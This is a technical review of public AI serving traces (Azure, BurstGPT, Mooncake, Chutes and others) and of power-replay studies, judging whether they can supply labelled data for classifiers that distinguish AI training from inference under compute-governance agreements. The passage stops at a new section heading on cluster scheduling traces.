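# Public traces from AI training and serving clusters as ground truth for workload classifiers

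## What is a workload classifier, and why would an AI agreement need one?

A workload classifier is a procedure that uses measurements of computing hardware to identify the kind of work the hardware is doing. The classes that matter for AI policy are training, which creates or changes a model; inference, in which a finished model answers queries; and everything else a computing cluster might do, such as running climate simulations or sitting idle. Some proposed international agreements would restrict large training runs and permit inference, which would require telling the two apart. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that many proposals for regulating computing power implicitly rely on this ability.

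An inspector would find it hard to tell training from inference because the same chips do both, in the same racks and on the same power supply. The party running the hardware (the operator) guards its code, data and models as trade secrets, and the party checking compliance (the verifier) has no reason to take a rival's word for what the machines are doing. The verifier must therefore rely on quantities it could measure, known as observables: electricity use, readings from counters on the chips, and traffic on the network cables. None of these measurements is labelled as training or inference.

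### What the chips do in training and in serving

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts a little at a time. Each iteration starts with a forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of examples through the network and compare its predictions with the right answers. In the backward pass, they calculate the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would alter the error. When many chips have each processed a share of the batch, they have to combine their gradients, often through an exchange called an all-reduce that leaves every chip with the same total. The optimiser update then changes the weights. A large run repeats this cycle thousands or millions of times over weeks or months.

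The repetition also shows in power draw. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, describe a high-power phase of computing followed by a low-power phase of communication, about once a second. In their model, computing takes 55 to 80% of each cycle, and the cycle's length varies because every step waits for the slowest chip. They simulated their power traces because they had no recordings from a large training cluster. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current drawn by a single NVIDIA H200 and found that the optimiser update made training stand out most. Inference has no optimiser update and no backward pass. The update is quieter than the other steps, probably because memory speed limits it.

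Serving a language model takes only forward passes, which come in two forms. Prefill reads the whole prompt at once, in a short burst of heavy computation. Decode then generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To avoid repeating work, the server keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a store called the KV cache, which some systems move between machines after prefill. Decoding for a single user would leave most of a chip idle, so servers process many requests together. With continuous batching, requests can join or leave the batch at every step, so the work keeps changing from one step to the next. Kimpson and colleagues therefore model decode power as noise spread over a broad band of frequencies, with prefill adding brief pulses at random moments. They chose the sizes of these fluctuations themselves, so their power model is an informed guess at what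 a power meter would record at a serving cluster.

Training and serving a large model both take many chips. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, far more than one chip's memory holds, so engineers split the weights into pieces and put one on each chip. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls these pieces weight shards. Training also has to store gradients and the optimiser's records, and it needs enough chips to finish in a reasonable time. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, expected a frontier training run that year to use tens of thousands of chips. Serving a large model also sends data between chips constantly, so heavy traffic alone does not prove that a cluster is training a model.

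Coordination among chips is a better clue. A conventional large training run locks all its chips to one cycle, whereas separate copies of a served model work independently. If the power draw of 10,000 identical units rises and falls in step, their total power swings 10,000 times as much as one unit's. If the units vary independently, the total swings only about 100 times as much, the square root of 10,000, because most of the fluctuations cancel. A meter far from the chips might therefore still detect a large training run.

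### Examples, labels and ground truth

A designer could write a classifier's rules by hand, for instance by flagging any site whose power oscillates about once a second. Alternatively, in supervised classification, the designer collects recordings of hardware doing known work and labels each one. Software reduces each recording to a set of features, such as the strength of the signal at different frequencies, and a fitting procedure searches for combinations of features that separate the labels. The designer then measures the error on a held-out test set of recordings that were not used in the fitting, because a classifier that had only memorised its examples would look perfect if it were tested on them.

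What a classifier's test shows depends on which recordings were held out from fitting. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded seventeen language models, ten times in each configuration, along with twenty-five kinds of non-AI work. They held out whole models, so their result applies to models the classifier was not fitted on. A random split would have put near-identical runs of the same model on both sides, and the classifier could have scored well by recognising the model. They acknowledge that the result does not extend to other chips, because every recording came from one H200. A single chip also does not exchange gradients with other chips, so the recordings lack the communication phase that dominates the readings at a facility's meter.

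Likewise, any test result holds only for cases like those in the data. Heim and colleagues raised this concern about the research available in 2024. The researchers had mostly produced their labelled data by running the workloads themselves, on few hardware configurations and probably with more uniform software than a commercial data centre would have.

Labels can also fail when someone infers them from the same measurements the classifier uses. Suppose a cluster's owner publishes utilisation readings without saying what the jobs were, and a researcher labels every steady stretch as training. A classifier fitted to those labels will reproduce the researcher's guesses, whether or not they are right. Ground truth means examples whose class somebody knows independently of the measurements, because they launched the job or inspected its code.

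A label also needs a stated scope, which may be a time window, a run or a facility. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, counts a five-second window as training only if it contains at least one complete optimiser step. A month-long training run will include windows without one, while the chips save their progress or wait for a repair. A single facility may also host both training and serving. Labels at these three levels therefore record different things, and a dataset may supply one without the others.

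A verifier can do without examples of forbidden work. Kimpson contrasts two approaches from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). In the first, the verifier runs permitted and prohibited work on its own chips, fits a classifier, and applies it to the operator's chips, hoping it transfers. In the second, the operator declares what it runs, the verifier gets temporary access to record the signatures of that permitted work, and a monitor later flags anything that departs from them. The second approach avoids the transfer problem but still depends on ground truth, because somebody must be sure that the work recorded during the visit was the work declared.

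### Five places to make a record

A time-ordered record of what a computer system did or emitted is called a trace. Data centres offer five main places to make one.

| Record | What it contains | Who produces it | Could a verifier own the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request log | Arrival times of queries, often with numbers of input and output tokens | The operator's serving software | No |
| Scheduler log | Jobs, with the chips each requested and used, and for how long | The operator's cluster software | No |
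| On-chip telemetry | Utilisation, memory use, power, temperature | Sensors on the chip, read through the operator's software | Not at present |
| Power meter | Current or power at a chip's supply cable, a rack or a whole site | Whoever installs the meter | Yes |
| Network tap | Timing, volume and perhaps content of data passing between machines | Whoever installs the tap | Yes, on conditions |

How far to trust an operator's logs depends on who might be cheating. Heim and colleagues rated billing records, such as the hardware a customer rents and the hours of use, as highly difficult or impossible to falsify, but they were considering a customer deceiving a cloud company. Under an agreement between states, the inspected party may be the cloud company itself or a laboratory that owns its data centre, and either one writes its own logs.

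Operators could falsify telemetry, although it looks more objective because it starts with a sensor. Their software reads the sensor, and Gargiulo and Kulp note that this software could report values nobody measured, or replay readings from an authorised job while a hidden one runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy in which the chip would sign its measurements with a private key held in secure hardware, so that a verifier could confirm where they came from. The verifier would then have to trust that the chip is secure against an owner with unlimited physical access to it.

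Power is the channel that a verifier could most plausibly control completely, because an inspector can clamp a meter around a cable without touching the operator's software. Kimpson and colleagues expect realistic meters to sit at the rack or the facility input and take about ten samples a second, a millionth of the rate of the probe that Gargiulo and Kulp clamped next to their chip. At those locations, power supplies have smoothed the signal and other machines have added their own power draw to it. A probe at the chip avoids both problems but requires physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

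The sources disagree about network taps. Kimpson and colleagues count them among the channels that require trusting hardware the operator controls. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that both sides could vet a common design and install it with safeguards against tampering and espionage. (Mauricio Baker is an author of both papers.) Even with a vetted design, tapping every link between chips would mean redesigning proprietary parts, some packaged with the chip, and encryption would hide the traffic's content unless the operator shared its keys.

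Of the sources in the table, request and scheduler logs can show what the work was, or at least hint at it, but the operator writes them. The verifier can own meters and taps instead, but their readings are unlabeled.

### How governance proposals came to depend on classification

Shavit ran into this problem while designing a 2023 scheme for checking AI training. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips against the operator's records of its training runs. The same chips also run climate models and other exempt work, and Shavit saw "no straightforward way" to tell from the chip which was which. This leaves a large gap, because until somebody finds a reliable method, some chips must be exempt from the logging, and the guarantee covers only those that the operator agrees to have monitored. Shavit was less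 worried about inference, because a served model's weights also sit in memory, where they could be fingerprinted in the same way and checked later.

Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies supply the missing method, which they called workload classification. They distinguished four stages in a model's life (design, training, enhancement such as fine-tuning, and deployment) and judged that providers could probably recognise large-scale pre-training and inference. A provider would list the hardware configurations big enough for frontier training, collect labelled data on workloads run or simulated on each, and set thresholds or fit classifiers. It would then compare the results with what customers declared and follow up on doubtful cases. They also proposed compute accounting, which estimates how much computation a customer has used. An agreement that limits only large runs would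 need both classification and accounting. They judged a third task, detailed workload verification (checking, for example, what data a run used), largely impossible at the time without seeing the customer's code or data.

O'Gara and colleagues adopt all three tasks. For classification, they suggest taking measurements from network switches as well as chips, but leave open which indicators would work best and how well they would resist manipulation. Baker and colleagues give classification a smaller role. Their plan has six layers of verification, including whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, and uses power sensors mainly to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. Unexplained power use, or declared jobs that run suspiciously slowly, would prompt further questions. They warn that inferring a chip's behaviour from outside is imprecise and suits agreements that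 can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computing. Their plan seems sounder for an agreement between rivals, because no accusation would have to rest on a classifier alone.

The most recent survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), rates twenty mechanisms by readiness. It rates workload classification as deployable now, but only where operators cooperate. When Ansari wrote the survey in April 2026, nobody had systematically tested these classifiers against deliberate evasion. Since June, researchers have begun to do so.

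Ansari also doubts that the line between training and inference will last. Developers increasingly improve results by using more computation when a model answers, so a rule about training may miss part of what makes a system capable. The measurable signatures of training and inference may also converge. Reinforcement learning already shows how this can happen. The model generates large numbers of answers, software scores them, and the chips then update the weights. For much of such a run, some of the hardware is doing prefill and decode. A classifier could correctly label those time windows as inference and still miss that the run as a whole is training.

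All of these schemes need labelled data to build a classifier and more labelled data to test it. Heim and colleagues suggested that developers could use the records Google and Alibaba had already released from their own clusters. Whether they were right depends on which public records, if any, pair a signal that a verifier could measure with a label that a verifier could trust.

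## What do published request traces from language-model services contain?

Request traces are the most common public records of AI serving. Companies that release them remove the text and usually keep each request's arrival time and the token counts for the prompt and the answer. About ten such datasets have appeared since 2023, ranging from a few hundred coding sessions to six billion requests.

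### Azure and BurstGPT

Microsoft Azure released the simplest traces. It collected the earliest on 11 November 2023 from two of its language-model services and published it with Splitwise, a paper about running prefill and decode on separate machines. Each row gives the time of the call, the number of tokens in the prompt and the number in the answer. The *Azure LLM inference trace 2024* has the same three columns and accompanied DynamoLLM, a paper on the performance and energy use of serving clusters. Its documentation dates the collection to 10–19 May 2024, although Azure's index of datasets calls it a one-week sample. Both traces have a CC-BY licence, which allows reuse with credit. *Auto-Scaling Heterogeneous Neural Processing Units for Energy and Cost-Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) describes an Azure coding trace with 1,667 requests a minute and an average of 2,556 input tokens and 23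 output tokens per request.

Privacy rules such as the EU's GDPR kept even Microsoft's researchers from seeing the prompts. For their experiments, they sent a model prompts of the recorded length and forced it to produce the recorded number of output tokens. They argue that the wording doesn't affect the performance they measured. That holds only if the server computes every prompt from scratch. Many servers now reuse work from earlier prompts, which they can do only when two prompts begin with the same text.

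Azure's later release covers models that accept images as well as text. Qiu, Biswas and colleagues (2025) published it in *ModServe* as the first open trace of this kind from production clusters. Unlike text-only requests, image requests require the server to fetch, resize and encode each image before prefill can start.

BurstGPT covers a much longer period than the Azure traces, but it comes from a small service. For *BurstGPT*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2024) logged 10.31 million requests over 213 days at a regional provider that offered OpenAI's models through Azure to over 3,000 users. About 95% of the requests came from other programs through the API, and the rest came from people chatting. Each row also records the model and whether the request came through the API or chat, and an answer length of zero marks a failure. The provider received about one request every two seconds on average.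 BurstGPT therefore records one Azure customer's demand, which is far below what a large data centre handles. Release 1.1, in Wang and colleagues' repository, covers only 121 days and has about 5.29 million rows, the row count that several later papers quote.

### A Mooncake record, field by field

Mooncake is the system that serves Kimi, the chatbot of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mooncake*, released a trace with an extra field that shows where prompts overlap. They printed two sample records:

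| Field | One sample | The other sample |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | 27482 | 30535 |
| input_length | 6955 | 6472 |
| output_length | 52 | 26 |
| hash_ids | 46 to 57, then 2353 and 2354 | 46 to 57, then 2366 |

The timestamp counts milliseconds from the start of the recorded hour, so these requests arrived about three seconds apart. Both lengths are in tokens. To produce the last field, Moonshot split each prompt into 512-token blocks, computed a hash for each block (a code that in practice only identical text reproduces), and replaced the hashes with arbitrary whole numbers. The samples fit this block size. The 6,955-token prompt fills thirteen blocks and part of a fourteenth, and its record has fourteen numbers. The 6,472-token prompt needs thirteen blocks, which also matches its record.

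Each hash depends on its own block and on every block before it, so two records share a number only if their prompts are identical from the first token to the end of that block. The samples share their first twelve numbers, so their prompts have the same first 12 × 512 = 6,144 tokens. A server that still held the KV cache from the earlier request could skip prefill for those tokens in the later one and run it only on the remaining 328, about 5% of the prompt. The true overlap may be a little longer, since a block that matches only in part gets a different number.

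The later prompt is shorter than the earlier one, so it is probably not the next turn of the same conversation, which would normally repeat everything said so far. More likely, an application put the same long instructions before both questions. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such repeated instructions as typical of requests from tools and agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task.

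The block numbers show that one request may have needed only a twentieth of the other's prefill, depending on what the server had kept in memory, even though their token counts alone suggest almost the same amount of work. The trace does not record actual cache hits, so it can't confirm whether this happened.

The 2025 paper came with three sets of records. The tool-and-agent set has 23,608 requests, the same number as the 2024 trace, averaging 8,596 input tokens and 182 output tokens. The conversation set has 12,031 requests, averaging 12,035 input tokens and 343 output tokens. Each of these two sets covers an hour of real use. The third set has 3,993 synthetic requests. Qin and colleagues mixed three public collections of conversations and long documents in equal parts, then generated arrival times from a Poisson process, in which requests arrive independently at a steady average rate.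 The synthetic set is useful for stress-testing a cache, but its timing is not evidence of how people use a service.

Kimi was busier than even the real sets show, because Moonshot sampled only a subset of requests. It favoured requests from the same session to preserve the overlaps between them. The two sets total about 360 million tokens. According to the 2025 paper, Kimi handled over 100 billion tokens a day, or about 4 billion an hour, so the two sets together contain less than a tenth of an average hour's tokens at that rate.

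### Larger releases and coding agents

Alibaba released records similar to Mooncake's with the paper *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025). The four traces each span about two hours and cover consumer chat, automated business tasks, reasoning and coding. They contain about 270,000 requests in total, according to a statistical summary, the *Qwen-Bailian Anonymous Dataset Overview*. Their blocks are 16 tokens long, compared with 512 in Mooncake's, so they show much more precisely where an overlap ends. They also record each request's type and its place in a conversation. The business trace has exactly 172,800 requests in 7,200 seconds, or 24 a second. Such a round number suggests that Alibaba sampled or capped the data, so the trace may not reflect the service's actual request rate.

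*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed far more of Alibaba's traffic, covering 3.54 billion requests to twelve models on a platform with roughly 10,000 chips. Its public release is a program that generates artificial requests with similar statistics, which Ecosyste.ms lists under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Engineers can generate as much data as they need, but only with the patterns that Xiang and colleagues chose to model.

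Two online marketplaces for AI models have since provided real records on that scale. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes 1.48 billion requests over four months to 55 or 57 models (the paper's table and text differ). Its records include the model's architecture and size, which the Azure and Mooncake traces lack. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, released records of every text request that the company Chutes logged between 11 April 2025 and 12 April 2026. The trace has 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users to 9,174 models. Each record has a start time, a completion time and the delay before the first token, so a reader can roughly separate prefill from decode. It also has anonymous codes for the user and the serving instance, which is the running copy of the model that handled the request.

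Traces from coding agents are different because one instruction from a person can set off dozens of model calls. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The sessions contain 357,161 model calls and the commands the agents ran between them. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes a smaller set of 393 Claude Code sessions whose users agreed to recording. The set keeps the timing, the overlaps between prompts and the branching into subagents, which are helper agents that work in parallel. Both groups recorded on the user's side of the connection, so their traces show what went to Anthropic or OpenAI and what came back, but not the machines that handled the requests.

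| Dataset | Period covered | Size | Fields beyond time and token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure 2023 | Collected 11 Nov 2023 | Two services | None |
| Azure 2024 | 10–19 May 2024 | Sample of two services | None |
| BurstGPT | 213 days | 10.31 million requests | Model, chat or API |
| Mooncake | One hour per real set | 35,639 real and 3,993 synthetic requests | Prompt overlap |
| Qwen-Bailian | About two hours per trace | About 270,000 requests | Prompt overlap, request type, conversation turn |
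| FineServe | Four months | 1.48 billion requests | Model, architecture, size |
| Chutes | Apr 2025–Apr 2026 | 6.12 billion requests | Model, user, serving instance, delays, cached tokens |
| TraceLab | Sep 2025–Jun 2026 | 357,161 model calls | Model, user, session, tool calls, cached tokens |
| AgentX | v1.0 release | 393 sessions | Prompt overlap, subagents |

### What the records establish about serving

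Together these datasets give a good picture of the demand on a serving cluster, where requests tend to come in bursts. A common measure of this is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by the average gap. It is 1 for a Poisson process and higher when requests cluster. Xiang and colleagues often found values above 1 at Alibaba, and no standard formula fitted every service. They attribute most of the bursts to a few large customers. Requests to a role-playing service, which people mostly use by typing, stayed smooth all day. On Chutes, Nixon and colleagues found values above 1 for most models, and busy periods tended to last.

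Daily cycles are less dependable. Alibaba's traffic peaked in the afternoon and fell sharply in the early morning, and BurstGPT's chat users were active mainly during office hours. But BurstGPT's API traffic followed no regular schedule, and Zhang and colleagues saw no pronounced daily cycle in request volume on their marketplace, which they attributed to its worldwide customers. An inspector therefore could not treat the lack of an overnight drop in traffic as a sign of training.

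Prompt and answer lengths vary just as widely, and they determine the balance between prefill and decode. In Alibaba's traces, the median business request has 574 input tokens and 39 output tokens, while the median reasoning request has 3,680 and about 1,670. The median call in AgentX has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Chat traffic alone therefore gives a classifier only a narrow sample of how inference can look on a chip.

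Cache reuse widens that range further. In TraceLab, the median call carries about 119,000 tokens of history that the server can retrieve from its cache, and only 875 new tokens. Zhu and colleagues calculate that 95.7% of all input tokens came from the cache. Chutes logged cache use only in the last two months, when most requests reused either almost all of their prompt or almost none of it. The operator's choice of cache size also affects reuse. When Qin and colleagues simulated a shared cache for the 2024 Mooncake trace, enlarging it from 1,000 to 50,000 blocks raised the hit rate from 34% to 55%. Two operators with the same customers could therefore do quite different amounts of computing, and the Azure and BurstGPT records don't contain enough information to determine those amounts.

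### What the records leave out

Researchers released these traces to help engineers make serving faster and cheaper. An engineer replays the recorded requests on a test system and measures its performance. NVIDIA's *Trace Replay with Mooncake Traces* documents a replay tool that fills each request with synthetic text of the right length. Replay works best if the records do not depend on the machines that originally handled the requests. Xiang and colleagues count it as an advantage that their data are "agnostic of serving system internals". A verifier needs data that do reflect those internals, because a classifier works on their physical signs.

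None of the production traces in the table records how many chips served a request, how the operator split the model across them, how much power the chips drew or what traffic passed between them. Model size is available for only some of the models. The Azure and Mooncake records do not identify the model, and Moonshot ran its published experiments on a dummy model with the architecture of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama to protect proprietary information. FineServe gives a size for each model. Readers can look up the sizes of the well-known open models that Chutes names, but 5,252 of the models on Chutes are private.

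Small research traces can include more detail about hardware. Ecosyste.ms' page on the *LLM Trace Archive* describes one that a research group collected on a cluster with an NVIDIA A10 chip. The cluster served the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the serving software is named. Somebody else could use these details to repeat the run with a power meter attached. However, such a small model on that chip has little in common with the large clusters that an agreement would cover.

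The labels are also limited because these traces don't link requests to machines. Each record describes one request, but labeling a window of time on a chip requires knowing which requests the chip was handling then. According to Nixon and colleagues, Chutes is the first public trace to combine a long, unsampled record with codes for serving instances, but an instance may occupy one chip or many. The trace also does not follow the hardware after an instance shuts down. Over two months, the number of instances serving one popular DeepSeek model fell as its token volume declined, and the freed chips could have served another model, trained one or sat idle.

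All of the real records are of inference, because serving software logs only the queries it answers and would not record a training run on neighboring machines. This makes the inference label fairly trustworthy for ordinary classifier building, since Microsoft or Chutes had little reason to fabricate customer requests. However, reinforcement learning runs can send requests to the same kind of serving software, and no field in these datasets would distinguish those requests from a customer's.

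These traces cover only serving, which limits what they can test. If somebody ran the requests on real hardware and recorded the power or network signals, the recordings could help estimate a classifier's false-alarm rate per window, meaning how often it mistakes serving for training. Measuring how often it misses a training run would require recordings of training.

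## Can request traces be converted into the power and network signals a verifier would measure?

Researchers can convert a request trace into a power or network signal by replay, running the recorded requests through a chosen model on real or simulated hardware. The trace records only the demand, so the researcher has to specify everything about the machines, and those choices can change the signal by a large factor.

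### How a replay works

The trace provides arrival times, token counts and, in Mooncake's case, the overlaps between prompts. The researcher chooses the model, the serving software, the type and number of chips, and the parallel layout (how the software splits the model across those chips). A client program then sends each request at its recorded time while a meter or tap records what the hardware does. Every window of the recording can be reliably labeled as inference because the researcher launched the job.

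Whoever replays a trace even has some choice over when requests arrive and how long the answers are. Qin and colleagues stopped each answer once it reached the recorded length, but a replay can also let the model finish naturally. NVIDIA's tool normally keeps the recorded arrival times, but a user can ignore them and keep a fixed number of requests in progress instead. The tool's tutorial replays the Mooncake trace on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the design Moonshot used in its own experiments.

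The serving software alone can make a large difference to how the same requests run. Qin and colleagues replayed their conversation trace on 16 machines, each with eight NVIDIA A800 chips, and varied only the rule for assigning requests to prefill machines. The average wait for the first token was 19.7 seconds under random assignment and 3.1 seconds under a rule that accounted for cached prompts across the cluster. On the tool-and-agent trace, vLLM used between 1.4 and 2.7 times as much chip time for prefill as Mooncake did, depending on its settings. This difference in prefill time would show up on a power meter. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) puts a chip's power at 80–90% of its rated maximum during prefill and 40–60% during decode.

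A simulation replaces the chips with formulas. It costs far less than a cluster and can represent a site that nobody would lend to a researcher, but the researcher must also specify how the workload produces the power and network signals.

### A worked example: moving one KV cache

The network traffic from the Mooncake request with 6,955 input tokens depends on the missing details. If the operator runs prefill and decode on separate machines, the request's KV cache has to be sent between them. The cache's size is the number of tokens times the bytes stored per token.

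In a model built like Llama 3.1 70B, each of the 80 layers stores a key and a value for every token. Each key or value consists of eight vectors (one for each "KV head") of 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

Qin and colleagues use the same figure, which they write as 320 KB. The request's cache is 6,955 times that size, or about 2.28 GB.

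DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values for each token into 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers. At two bytes per number, a model of that design needs 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token, or 0.49 GB for the request. A link rated at 200 gigabits a second carries at most 25 GB a second, so the transfer would take at least 91 milliseconds for the Llama-style model and 20 for the DeepSeek-style one. These minimum times differ almost fivefold, and the trace does not record which kind of model answered the request.

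Prompt reuse widens the range further. This request shares 6,144 tokens with a later one. If Moonshot numbered blocks in order of appearance, those tokens had probably appeared in an earlier request too, because their blocks have much lower numbers than this request's last two. The server may then have had to compute only the last 811 tokens. The amount of data that crossed the network would depend on which machines already held the rest.

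| Where the cache was | Tokens' worth of cache sent | Llama-style model | DeepSeek-style model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill and decode share the same chips | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The decode machine already holds the shared part | 811 | 0.27 GB, 11 ms | 0.06 GB, 2 ms |
| The decode machine holds nothing | 6,955 | 2.28 GB, 91 ms | 0.49 GB, 20 ms |
| The prefill machine first fetches the shared part from a third machine, then sends everything on | 13,099 | 4.29 GB, 172 ms | 0.92 GB, 37 ms |

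The largest figure is about 75 times the smallest nonzero one. A classifier that treated any transfer over 1 GB as a sign of training would wrongly flag the Llama-style model in two of the four cases and the DeepSeek-style model in none.

The shape of the transfer also varies. Mooncake sends each layer's cache while prefill is still running, so the 2.28 GB would leave as 80 pieces of about 28 MB each. The software also cuts transfers into 16 KB slices, which may go through different network cards. A tap on one cable might therefore record a long, low-rate flow instead of the burst the simple calculation predicts. The calculated times are also minimums. In a test with four 200-gigabit links, Qin and colleagues measured 87 GB a second, compared with a theoretical 100.

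With coding agents, the amount of network traffic depends heavily on whether each turn moves the whole cache or only the part for new tokens. vLLM reports that agent sessions in one collection reached roughly 80,000 tokens by the thirtieth turn, while each turn typically added a few hundred to a few thousand. For the Llama-style model, moving the whole cache at 80,000 tokens would send about 26 GB per turn, compared with 0.33 GB for 1,000 new tokens.

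### Power measured on real machines

Power is harder to calculate from a model's design, so researchers have measured it. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (October 2026) recorded the power draw of individual chips every 100 milliseconds during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs. The main fine-tuning runs each used four NVIDIA chips in one machine (L40S, A100, H100 or H200), and the serving runs used one, two or four. The researchers link to open code and an online explorer, and promise to release the complete dataset once a venue accepts the paper.

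Some of the serving runs replay BurstGPT. The two main excerpts last 20 minutes each, one with fairly steady traffic at 5.1 requests a second and the other with burstier traffic at 1.6. Both are much busier than BurstGPT's average. The replays keep the recorded arrival times and prompt lengths but not the response lengths, because each response runs until the model ends it.

The pattern of arrivals affected the power signal more than any other setting. When traffic was sparse or bursty, the chips sat idle between requests, and the steepest one-second changes in power grew about twentyfold. The default serving test instead keeps 32 requests in progress and forces every answer to 512 tokens, so the requests start and finish at similar times and power rises and falls in a regular cycle. Real users would rarely produce such a cycle, and a detector that looks for the rhythm of training might mistake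 the cycle for training, so it is better to replay real arrivals when estimating a false-alarm rate.

Another problem with LLM-PowerTrace is that Wang and colleagues measured the two classes with different tools, logging instantaneous power for fine-tuning and a smoothed average for serving. A classifier could learn to recognise the smoothing and still score well on held-out runs. The fine-tuning runs also save their progress every four optimiser steps by default, and power drops each time. A large pre-training run would save far less often, so a classifier that relied on those drops would probably miss it.

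Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured the power used by jobs that span several machines. They used machines with four H100s each at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado and read the chips' own sensors every 0.1 seconds. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on up to 16 machines (64 chips), trained the image generator Stable Diffusion v2, and served Llama 3 70B on one machine. The recordings are public. The serving load came from benchmark prompts sent at set rates, so the serving recordings are labelled examples of inference but not replays of a real trace.

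In the training and fine-tuning runs, average power and its standard deviation both rose in proportion to the number of machines. The standard deviation is expected to grow this way when the chips' power rises and falls together, whereas independent variation would make it grow with the square root of the number of machines. This is weak evidence about the power cycle of individual training steps, though, because the standard deviation covers the whole run, including start-up and pauses to evaluate the model. In the 16-machine image runs, power swung between about 12 and 48 kW, which Vercellino and colleagues attribute to evaluation. The serving machine's power levelled off near 2.8 kW at 25 requests a second, with occasional sudden drops.

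### From one server to a whole site

Vercellino and colleagues used their recordings to simulate a year at two imaginary sites. The first, a 10 MW site with about 2,840 machines, runs training and fine-tuning jobs. The simulation draws these jobs at random, following patterns in a published job log from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, then queues them and adds up the recorded power of the running jobs. The second, a 1 MW site with about 284 machines, serves requests, and its demand follows the daily and weekly variation in the Azure traces. At each step, the simulation calculates how many machines the demand requires and gives each one a recording made at a suitable request rate.

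The simulation was meant for planning grid connections and seems adequate for that, but it discards too much detail for a classifier. It advances one minute at a time, so it can't show a training cycle of about a second. The simulated training site also runs thousands of separate jobs a day, built from recordings of at most 16 machines, and never includes the single huge run that an agreement would restrict.

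Wilkins and colleagues follow the request trace more closely. They use the arrival times and token counts to estimate how many requests a server is handling at each moment. A small neural network converts that number and its latest change into one of about ten power levels. The method then picks a value at random from the spread of power measured at that level. They fitted it to power recordings of seven models on Azure servers with eight A100s or H100s, taken every 250 milliseconds.

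On recordings kept out of the fitting, the typical error in total energy was below 5% for conventional models and about 11% for two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. For those two models, the simulated fluctuations also matched the real ones poorly over time. This is a serious limitation because many of the largest models, including DeepSeek-V3, use a mixture-of-experts design.

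Wilkins and colleagues then simulated a day in a hall of 240 servers, using Azure's 2024 coding trace. The standard deviation of power, divided by its average, fell from 0.583 for one server to 0.127 for the whole site. However, they had shifted each server's copy of the trace by a random amount of time so that the bursts would not coincide. At a distant meter, serving should differ from a synchronised training run by its smoother total power, but the smoothness here follows largely from the assumption that servers' bursts are not aligned. They acknowledge that more strongly correlated traffic would smooth out less.

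None of these studies compared a simulated site with the meter readings of a real one. Wilkins and colleagues could not have checked their simulated hall against the source of the Azure trace, because Microsoft has not said how large that facility was or what size of model it served. Their accuracy tests cover only single servers and use Poisson arrivals, which are smoother than most real traffic.

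The LLM-PowerTrace study did test predictions against real request arrivals, but only within single machines. Wang and colleagues fitted a formula that calculates power from the number of requests in progress and the model, chip and settings. For the BurstGPT replays, its median error in average power was between 2% and 6%, depending on the hardware and model. Predicted and measured power, compared second by second, had a median correlation of 0.83. But the formula underestimated the steepest changes in power by a factor of about 1.3, and a classifier may depend on those changes.

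There is less evidence for network signals. For some serving runs, LLM-PowerTrace includes counters of the data moving between chips inside a machine, but none of the three studies recorded traffic between machines.

### When replay tests the classifier, and when it tests the simulator

Replay gives useful test data when the feature a classifier relies on comes from the hardware. A researcher could replay the Azure trace on a rack of servers with an independent meter on the supply cable. The batching software and power supplies would then shape the signal in ways the researcher did not choose, so a false alarm would be a real error by the classifier for that model, software and chip. A broader claim would require repeating the test across the settings that the trace leaves out, such as the cache design. A classifier that passes only with a DeepSeek-style cache is not ready for use on an operator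 who might have a different one.

Tests on simulated signals can be circular. For conventional models, Wilkins and colleagues' program draws each power value independently of the previous one while the server stays at the same level, which produces noise spread evenly across all frequencies. Kimpson and colleagues made a similar assumption about decode when they simulated facility power to test their training detector. A classifier that identifies inference by this noise would do well on either dataset, but its score would mostly show that it had detected the modellers' assumption.

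A classifier that raises false alarms on a plausible simulated load deserves suspicion. Raising none is weaker evidence that it works, because the simulation may leave out difficult features of real signals. Running the same classifier on real recordings and on simulated versions of the same requests, then comparing the false-alarm rates per window, could show whether this happens. Wilkins et al. and Wang et al. had the paired data to do this for a single machine, but they were writing for grid planners and data-centre engineers and reported errors in power and energy instead.

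## What do cluster scheduling traces contain, and how reliable are their training and inference labels?

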